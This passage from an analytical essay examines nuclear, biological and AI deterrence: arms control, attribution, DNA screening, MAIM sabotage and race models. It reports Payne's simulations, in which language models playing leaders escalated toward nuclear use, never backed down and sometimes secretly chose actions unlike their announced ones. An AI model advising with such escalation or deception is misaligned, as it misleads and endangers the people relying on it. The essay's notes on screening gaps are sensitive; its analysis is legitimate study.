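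Former US defence secretaries also disagree about the role of luck. In *Luck in war*, Hatfield contrasts McNamara, who said of the Cuban crisis that "we lucked out", with Donald Rumsfeld, who credited the peaceful end of the Cold War to courage and resolve. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that overconfidence in human control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and examines why officials and scholars have failed to learn this from past crises. Officials have a reason to exaggerate their control. Mian and Pelopidas point out that a threat of retaliation works only if others believe the system is dependable, so admitting its weaknesses would undermine the policy. The standard of safety required is also almost impossibly high. The journalist Eric Schlosser calculated that if one American weapon had been stolen or had exploded by mistake, the system would still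 have been 99.99857 per cent successful.

Luck and deterrence can both be part of the explanation. Arkhipov may have refused to fire because he understood what would follow, which is how Waltz expected nuclear weapons to affect people. But he was aboard B-59 rather than another submarine by chance. Petrov was influenced less by fear of retaliation than by doubt about his instruments. Secure forces still make it safer to wait when a warning is in doubt, because a government that knows it can retaliate later has less need to act immediately.

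War between nuclear powers has been possible for only about 77 years, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. That is too short a period to determine how much luck helped prevent nuclear war.

| Assumed yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 4% | 4% |

The long peace is good evidence against a constant nuclear war risk of 4 per cent a year or more. It is weak evidence for a risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent, since so long a peace is only twice as likely at the lower figure. Near misses add less evidence than they seem to. A 2014 Chatham House report, *Too Close for Comfort*, described 13 cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of getting through all 13 without war would have been 25 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would have been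 88 per cent. The fact that none led to war makes the smaller figure more plausible but does not rule out the larger one.

### Arms control after New START

The New START treaty, which expired on 5 February 2026, had limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Its end left the two largest arsenals without legal limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both governments said they were still observing the limits.

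President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear rival no longer made sense because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, accepted that the treaty had faults but said its end was still a loss. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow and Washington had gone six months without limits or talks on replacing them.

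China's arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020, from about 200 warheads to more than 600, and the Pentagon expects about 1,000 by 2030. This changes the problem because three rivals cannot each match the other two combined. Suppose Russia and the United States each have 1,550 deployed warheads and China has 1,000. If American planners want to match both rivals combined, they need 2,550. If Russia then insists on matching the United States, the American target rises to 3,550, and each further round adds another 1,000.

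Mutual assured destruction does not require equal numbers, though. If the United States could be sure that 400 warheads would survive and reach their targets, it would meet McNamara's standard however many its enemies had. Larger enemy arsenals matter to deterrence mainly if they make those 400 easier to destroy. Losing the inspections may therefore do as much harm as losing the limits, because planners who cannot check a rival's forces tend to prepare for the worst.

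On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan had used the phrase in 1984, and he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev repeated it in a joint statement the next year (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*), and Putin said that the statement would not force anyone to comply. China has for years resisted discussing denuclearisation with Washington and Moscow, and the promised dialogue does not oblige it to do so.

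### Whether AI could expose hidden forces

AI could weaken deterrence by making submarines and mobile missiles easier to find. Horowitz and colleagues explain that these forces survive largely because an enemy cannot find and track them for long enough to attack. Machine learning could search huge amounts of satellite imagery and sensor data for signs of them, and uncrewed vessels could follow submarines. Horowitz and colleagues also stress that a disarming strike would remain difficult, because the attacker would need to know the positions of these forces in real time.

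Detection would have to become very good before it threatened a large fleet. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. At 80 per cent it would be 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it would be 60 per cent. These figures assume that finding one submarine doesn't make the others easier to find, but a breakthrough in sensing might expose them all at once. Small arsenals would become vulnerable first. Britain and France each aim to keep at least one missile submarine on patrol, so if an enemy could track that one submarine, the country would lose most of its protection.

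A government that merely suspected its submarines were no longer safe might build more weapons, spread them among more commanders, or prepare to launch as soon as a warning arrived. All three steps would make retaliation more certain, but the last two would also make a mistaken launch more likely.

Cyberattacks raise a similar worry, and *Hacking Nuclear Stability* tested it in a war game with 580 human players. Fear of cyber weaknesses in their own nuclear systems gave players no immediate reason to strike first. Overconfidence in their ability to hack the enemy's systems was more dangerous, because it encouraged more aggressive plans against the enemy's nuclear forces. Players in a game risk nothing, so the result may not carry over to a real crisis. But it suggests that governments should worry about exaggerated faith in a new technology as well as its real effects.

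### Whether AI could shorten decisions

AI could also change how leaders interpret a warning. Horowitz and colleagues say automation could help by sorting information faster, reducing human error and giving people more time to think. But software that works well in familiar conditions can fail in new ones, and nobody has examples of a real nuclear attack to train it on. An enemy might also fool an image-recognition system with false data. Operators may not catch such errors, because people tend to trust a machine that has usually been right, although Petrov did not trust his warning system, perhaps because it was new.

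The three researchers expect states that fear losing their ability to retaliate to accept the most dangerous kinds of automation. A state that expects a disarming strike might want a system that fires back without human involvement, while a more secure state can keep people in charge of every step. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement leaves room for software that assesses the situation and recommends a response.

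Maas, Matteucci and Cooke concluded that AI in or around nuclear forces had a much higher potential for global catastrophe than armed drone swarms, which were unlikely to kill a million people in the near future because of the cost and number of drones required. Nuclear arsenals already exist, and one piece of bad advice from an AI system could be enough to set them off.

### Language models in simulated crises

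In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave when they play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

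No model gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides found each other's threats credible, the conflict sped up, the opposite of what deterrence theory predicts. All-out attacks on cities and other strategic targets were rare but did happen.

Accounts differ on how often the models used nuclear weapons. The 95% figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats of nuclear strikes, so it does not mean that AI started a full nuclear war that often. In *It's so over*, Belshaw cites Payne's own summary that almost all games included the use of battlefield nuclear weapons and three-quarters reached threats of strategic attack.

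The results also depended on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, whereas GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. A model that seemed passive in one setting became willing to launch a strategic attack in another. There were too few games to treat these differences as fixed traits, and newer models might behave differently.

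Payne's study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported on it, and no humans played the same games for comparison. Every game also produced a winner, which may have rewarded escalation more than real politics does. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

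Payne told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but that such systems already advise human strategists. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise predicts that AI will matter most through its effect on how people think about escalation and bargaining. War games like Payne's can show where a general should distrust a model's advice, such as when it fails to suggest backing down. Neither these games nor the human games of the Cold War can give the probability of a real war. According to Mian and Pelopidas, the most famous game designers of the early 1960s could not get a nuclear war to start in their games, which was the opposite of Payne's problem.

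## Why threats of retaliation are weak against biological attack

Threats of retaliation deter only attackers who expect to be identified, which makes them weaker against biological attack than against nuclear attack. A government can usually tell within minutes who fired a nuclear missile, but after a biological attack it might need weeks to learn that anyone had attacked and years to work out who.

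A biological attack would leave most of the victim's ability to strike back intact, because germs do not destroy missiles. In 2020 COVID-19 infected about a quarter of the crew of the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* and put the ship out of action, but an epidemic ashore would be unlikely to reach a submarine already at sea. A nuclear power could still carry out its threat if it knew who had attacked it.

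### Knowing who attacked

People fall ill days after a release, often far from where it happened, and their doctors may see nothing unusual. When followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984, health officials first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned that the contamination was deliberate about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused members of his own commune.

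The anthrax letters of 2001 were obviously an attack, but their wording imitated Islamist terrorists, and people at first suspected al-Qaeda and Iraq. The FBI then spent years investigating a scientist named Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Meanwhile, geneticists found four rare mutations in the spores and looked for them in more than 1,000 laboratory samples. The search led to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the president had retaliated in October 2001, he might have bombed a country that had nothing to do with the letters.

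The origin of COVID-19 has been even harder to trace. American intelligence agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but they disagreed about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, and most had low confidence in their conclusions. The question remains open almost seven years after the first cases.

Investigators can identify a poisoner more easily when the poison is rare and there are few suspects. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the British foreign ministry said Russia had "highly likely" used the toxin epibatidine on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Navalny died in a Russian prison, where few others could have reached him. Investigators would face far more suspects if a contagious disease had already crossed several borders.

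### Replying with germs

In 2015 the risk researcher Seth Baum suggested that states might replace nuclear weapons with non-contagious biological ones, which could threaten large populations without causing a nuclear winter or a pandemic. Koblentz, a biological weapons scholar at George Mason University, replied that such weapons could do unacceptable damage but that no state could be sure they would. Wind, sunlight and immunity change the effect of a release, and the enemy may have masks, antibiotics or vaccines.

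The need for secrecy also makes biological weapons a poor deterrent. To deter an enemy with anthrax, a government would have to reveal that it had some. The enemy could then stock up on antibiotics, and the government would have admitted to breaching the Biological Weapons Convention. Missile submarines avoid this problem because an enemy can know that they exist without knowing where they are.

### Attackers without a country, and accidents

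Retaliation also requires a target that can be attacked. Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological attacks failed for technical reasons, lived among the people it was trying to kill, so Japan could send police after the group but could not fire missiles at it. The threat of prison deters some would-be murderers, but not those who expect to die in the attack or who want everyone to die. Governments can threaten states that shelter such a group, as the United States threatened the Taliban in 2001, but this does not work if the group buys its equipment openly and needs no state's help.

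Threats of retaliation cannot deter an accidental release. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, by most accounts because workers had failed to replace an air filter. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and kept to that story for more than a decade. Fines and lost grants can make laboratories more careful, but a threat of military retaliation could make an accident worse by giving a government another reason to hide the leak while other countries still had time to prepare.

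### When the disease comes home

States do have one strong reason not to release a contagious agent, since it may spread back to their own people. Something like this happened to Japan in 1942, when its army spread cholera and other diseases in eastern China and then advanced into the contaminated area. A Japanese prisoner said that more than 10,000 of the army's soldiers fell ill and 1,700 died.

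An attacker could try to vaccinate its population first. For outbreaks of the disease described earlier, with an R of 3 and 50 per cent fatality, to die out, more than two-thirds of people would need to be immune. Suppose a country of 100 million vaccinates 80 per cent of its people with a vaccine that fully protects 80 per cent of recipients. Only 64 per cent are immune, and each case still infects 1.08 others on average. About 5 per cent of the population would catch the disease, and 2.6 million people would die. With 90 per cent coverage, 72 per cent would be immune and outbreaks would die out, unless the virus changed enough to escape the vaccine.

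Vaccinating 90 million people against a disease that nobody has would be hard to hide, though a government might disguise it as a routine programme. Leaders might also misjudge how well the vaccine works, or protect only the army and the ruling party and let others die. A regime facing certain defeat might not care how many of its own people died. The risk of a disease spreading back to the attacker's population is therefore much more likely to deter a calm government with something to lose than a desperate or badly informed one. It offers little protection against attacks with agents that are not contagious, such as anthrax.

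### The American renunciation and the Soviet programme

The United States once had a large biological arsenal. President Richard Nixon renounced it on 25 November 1969, saying that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His advisers also saw that germs were a cheap weapon that poorer countries might copy, while the United States already had nuclear bombs. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that germs were useless as a deterrent because America would never use them, and that America would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

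The renunciation cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, yet it expanded its own weapons programme at almost the same time. A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, set up in the early 1970s, hid much of the work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared plague, anthrax and smallpox for use in war. Some of those involved later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected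 to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, but their hosts denied any weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union made these weapons even though American missiles could have destroyed it throughout those years. It never used them against the West, perhaps because it feared nuclear retaliation, because it feared the germs would spread to its own people, or because the two sides never went to war. The record is therefore consistent with the idea that the threat of punishment can discourage a state from using biological weapons, but it is evidence against the idea that the threat discourages a state from developing them.

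The Soviet case is also the best argument that a treaty without verification cannot be trusted. However, the 1991 visits suggest that inspectors might have argued about what they saw, because a fermenter, unlike a missile silo, may have an innocent purpose. The norm against biological weapons was still strong enough that Soviet leaders went to great trouble to hide their work. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and attributes much of this to the convention. The weapons' unreliability on the battlefield probably also limited their spread.

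### Treaty talks in late 2026

Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when member states set up a working group on seven subjects, including compliance, scientific advice and help for countries that suffer an attack. The group must report to a review conference in 2027.

By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. But the group works by consensus, and every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole document fails. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned language about "legally-binding" verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another old dispute, over exports, in which some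 states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, expects a deal but warned that the process could collapse without one. Even with a deal, inspections would not start soon. CBW Events reports clear agreement that the 2027 conference should create another working group to discuss compliance and verification.

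### The case for threatening states anyway

Some governments think nuclear weapons can deter a biological attack. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* (2024) notes that the United States, Britain, France and Russia all reserve the right to use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear strategic attacks, though it calls for rethinking this policy.

Iraq in 1991 is the usual example of threats deterring a biological attack. It had filled about 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents. Before the Gulf War, the US secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister that Americans would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Iraq used neither against the coalition, and some Iraqi officials later said that fear of a nuclear response had held them back. Scott Sagan, a critic of nuclear safety practices, doubted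 this explanation because President George H. W. Bush's letter to Saddam Hussein had threatened the same severe response if Iraq destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq still set fire to more than 600 wells. Bush had also privately decided against using nuclear weapons. Sagan worried that such threats could pressure a later president into carrying them out to avoid looking weak.

The Iraqi case is reasonable evidence that threats of retaliation can deter a known enemy with an army in the field, but we can infer little from it about deterring a secret release that might pass for a natural outbreak.

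Better forensics could narrow that gap. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an NTI essay collection, includes an essay on attribution as a deterrent. The collection focuses on states' motives because rich governments can probably evade controls on materials and knowledge.

A little algebra shows what forensics would have to achieve. Let a be the chance that the victim blames a state that has attacked, and f the chance that it blames the same state when that state has done nothing. Let r be the chance that blame leads to retaliation, and D the damage retaliation would do. By attacking, the state adds this much to its expected loss:

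(a − f) × r × D

The table uses invented values for a and f, with r at 50 per cent and D at 100.

| Attack | Blamed if guilty (a) | Blamed if innocent (f) | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 99% | 1% | 49 |
| Disease, poor forensics | 30% | 10% | 10 |
| Disease, better forensics | 60% | 2% | 29 |

Reducing false accusations strengthens deterrence, as does identifying more attackers correctly. A state that expects to be blamed whether or not it attacks has less to lose by attacking. A country that wrongly blames another for a natural outbreak could also start a nuclear war.

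Tools for identifying which laboratory designed a piece of DNA are improving. In a public contest in 2020, the best software included the right laboratory in its top ten guesses about 95 per cent of the time. But the laboratories in the contest had shared their designs openly, whereas a weapons programme would keep its designs secret and might even copy another laboratory's style. Identifying the laboratory would also not show whether its government had ordered the attack or a member of staff had acted alone.

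### Making an attack fail

Deterrence by denial does not depend on knowing who attacked, and publicity strengthens it. A government can publicise its vaccine stockpile but would have to hide a stockpile of anthrax. An assessment quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* describes Britain's 2023 biological security strategy as implicitly based on denial. There is little direct evidence that good defences have ever deterred an attacker, so the case for them rests mainly on the lives they would save in an attack or accident.

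Early detection gives health authorities more time to respond. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before any case of paralysis, and health authorities offered children extra vaccinations. Researchers in San Diego detected new coronavirus variants in wastewater up to two weeks before hospitals did. If cases triple every five days, there are only about 5% as many to deal with when the response begins two weeks earlier. Air sampling for attacks has a worse record. Between 2003 and 2014 the American BioWatch system detected harmful microbes well over a hundred times, but never because of an attack.

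Masks help, but how much depends on the type of mask and on whether people wear it. A trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh found that giving out masks and promoting them raised mask use from 13 to 42 per cent and cut confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9 per cent. Respirators, which seal against the face, filter out at least 95 per cent of particles in laboratory tests, but they protect less if they fit poorly.

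Some of the clearest evidence for cleaning indoor air comes from an experiment in Lima, where researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward into enclosures of guinea pigs. When ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling were off, 35 per cent of the animals were infected, compared with 9.5 per cent when the lamps were on. The lamps don't prevent people from infecting each other outside the treated room.

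Vaccines have the best record of the defences against disease, but they take the longest to arrive. Trials showed that the first COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 95 per cent of symptomatic cases, within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. One widely cited modelling study estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, though other researchers have published much lower figures. A faster and deadlier disease could cause most of its deaths before the first doses arrived, so the other defences would have to protect people until then.

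Several measures can together stop an epidemic even if none of them could do so alone. If each infected person infects three others on average (an R of 3), cutting transmission by 35 per cent lowers R to 1.95, and the disease keeps spreading. Three independent measures that each achieved the same cut would lower R to about 0.82, and the outbreak would shrink.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening DNA orders works before an attack, by making it harder to obtain the parts of a dangerous microbe. A company that makes DNA to order compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and fills, delays or refuses the order. Many large companies already do this voluntarily.

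Tests show that screening DNA orders can work but has gaps. In a test reported in 2024, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could get through screening software undetected. After developers updated the software, it detected about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

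On 5 November 2026 the United States made screening compulsory for part of the synthetic DNA market. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers and orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency in charge of standards would have enough money.

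Other experts quoted in the article see larger gaps in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that suppliers do not have to screen sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, so an attacker might split an order for short pieces among several companies. The policy also leaves out privately funded buyers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that biologists can alter microbes without ordering DNA at all.

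Closing the gap for private buyers would take a law, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says one has already been drafted. One candidate is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. It would require the commerce secretary to regulate the security of DNA synthesis. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. But in July Legis1 (2026), summarising a Congressional Research Service report, counted five competing biosecurity bills and no unified approach.

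American law would not bind foreign suppliers either. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis companies, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to follow them. Suppliers that do not need American customers would not have this reason to comply, and an attacker would need to find only one such supplier.

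## Whether deterrence can work in a race to build superintelligent AI

The best-known plan for deterring a race to superintelligence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed it in 2025. Like the screening of DNA orders, it relies on denial, but its tools are spying, hacking and, as a last resort, missiles.

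### How the threat of sabotage would work

A state that alone controlled a superintelligence might soon invent weapons that could disarm its nuclear rivals. If it lost control of the system, those rivals would be in danger anyway. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no rival could trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Rivals would rather wreck the project than let it finish, and a state that expected this would have less reason to start one.

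The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Hendrycks's example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. The original proposal also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks as critical abilities.

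Governments would look for such projects by spying on laboratories. If they found one, they could respond in steps:

1. secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run
2. open cyberattacks on the project
3. physical attacks on its data centres
4. wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

Starting with a mild step gives the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain the steps in advance, let rivals inspect data centres, and build those centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

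Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is practical because a leading AI project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could delay supplies of the best chips for months or years.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but here a state threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Because the state would act before any attack, it doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike or a way to identify an attacker. The risk of sabotage could also deter a developer who would never learn who was responsible.

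The drawback is that governments would have to act on a forecast. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line. By contrast, a data centre training a superintelligence might look much like one running a chatbot.

### What a rival could see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress. New algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter as much, and they are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior American officials said it had surprised them.

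A government could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. False alarms like this could be common if real bids were rare. Suppose there are 100 large AI projects and only one is a bid for superintelligence. If spies recognise a real bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the other projects, a suspicion has only about a 15 per cent chance of being right.

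A spy who can monitor a laboratory's progress can probably steal its secrets too, so the laboratory has good reason to keep spies out. Each side would also want to hide how advanced it was. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models away from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see inside and sabotage them.

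Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat depends on states noticing when a rival crosses the line, which they could not do without inspections. Ordinary spying might be enough at first, as it was in the Cold War before the superpowers agreed to inspections. But American spies in the 1960s could count missile silos in satellite photographs, and an algorithm leaves no evidence that is as easy to see.

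Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is right, and it is a reason to want better monitoring, but it doesn't show that governments would make good decisions about sabotage without better monitoring.

### Where to draw the line

A ban on fully automated AI research would be hard to enforce, because developers could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Anthropic says it leaves 26 per cent of its research largely to AI. That is well short of full automation, but a foreign government might not be able to tell when the share had reached 90 or 99 per cent.

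MIRI adds that developers themselves struggle to predict what a model will be able to do. A system trained for ordinary programming might also be good at AI research, and its developers can improve it after training, sometimes in ways they did not foresee.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be useful even if it is somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a rival might never see an intelligence recursion begin, while a blackout would be obvious whatever the exact threshold.

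Rivals may also have too little time to respond. The critic David Abecassis thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest it would take months to years. If inspectors visited every 90 days, they would discover a violation 45 days after it began, on average. That would leave more than four months to stop a recursion that took six months, but one that took two weeks would usually be over before inspectors arrived.

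MIRI would move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Governments could monitor factories and buildings more easily than research, and would have longer to act. But this earlier line would also delay useful AI, which MAIM is supposed to allow.

### When sabotage is not enough

Sabotage might only slow a project down. Developers who notice that someone has tampered with a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. MIRI says the computer worm Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have. If a similar attack destroyed 11 per cent of a project's chips and slowed its work in proportion, a year's work would take about 13 and a half months. In the war games that MIRI's critique describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides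 kept going.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, identify a flaw in the incentives. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses much the same thing, so it might as well try. Suppose a project costs 1 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage stops it with probability s, the expected gain from trying is:

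100(1 − s) − 1

This is positive unless sabotage works more than 99 per cent of the time. If sabotage worked only half the time, deterring the attempt would require a further punishment worth more than 98. The calculation assumes that nobody could punish a state whose project had succeeded. MIRI expects that governments would need to threaten punishment on this scale, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make MAIM more like MAD and more likely to escalate out of control.

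Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. That state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. They now describe MAIM as a way to give states some years to agree on something more stable. This claim is easier to defend than a promise of assured malfunction, but it means MAIM might slow a race without stopping it.

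Even a delay might be hard to maintain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers would get better at training one model across many sites. If these advances halved the number of chips needed each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 3,100 in five years, which a government could hide far more easily.

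Better security could also make the threat more violent. If AI systems found and fixed security flaws in their own project, rivals might be unable to hack it and have only missiles left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a superintelligence was being trained there, and the data centre might belong to a nuclear-armed country. Each side might also strike early because it expected the other to, as in a nuclear crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing a rival's best models.

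In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI projects harder to disrupt, which is almost the opposite of keeping them open to sabotage. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War and hope that resilience will deter conflict. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A government with a well-protected AI industry would have less to fear from sabotage, and so less reason to panic. But a rival might see the same protection as preparation for an unstoppable bid for dominance.

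### Why a shared catastrophe may not stop a race

Tan, whose work includes the first-strike formula for nuclear war, argues that the danger of AI might have no effect on a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though a state that builds an uncontrollable system would suffer along with everyone else. AGI means AI that can do any mental task at least as well as people can.

His model has two states, each able to deploy an AGI. Let V be the value of a safe system, π the chance that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D each state's loss in a catastrophe. The state that comes second gets a share S of the prize. The expected results are:

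First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a state compares coming first with coming second, and deploying first is better whenever:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D does not appear in this condition. It does affect whether deploying an AGI is worthwhile at all, which requires:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

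When V lies between these two thresholds, states deploy a system even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, deploying lowers a state's result by 10, and the state that comes second gets nothing. The table shows one state's expected result for two sizes of catastrophe, and includes the case where neither state deploys.

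| Outcome | If catastrophe costs 1,000 | If catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| This state deploys first | −130 | −330 |
| Its rival deploys first | −200 | −400 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

In Tan's race, both states would prefer that neither deployed superintelligent AI. But a state that is sure its rival will deploy raises its payoff by 70 if it goes first, however bad the catastrophe would be. Unlike in a nuclear standoff, waiting leads to defeat and leaves the danger unchanged.

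The state most afraid of an AI catastrophe could be the keenest to race if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170 when a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, and to 270 when it counts as a loss of 2,000. The rival may also think its own system is the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. For similar reasons, Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would shock states into slowing down unless it also changed the rewards of winning.

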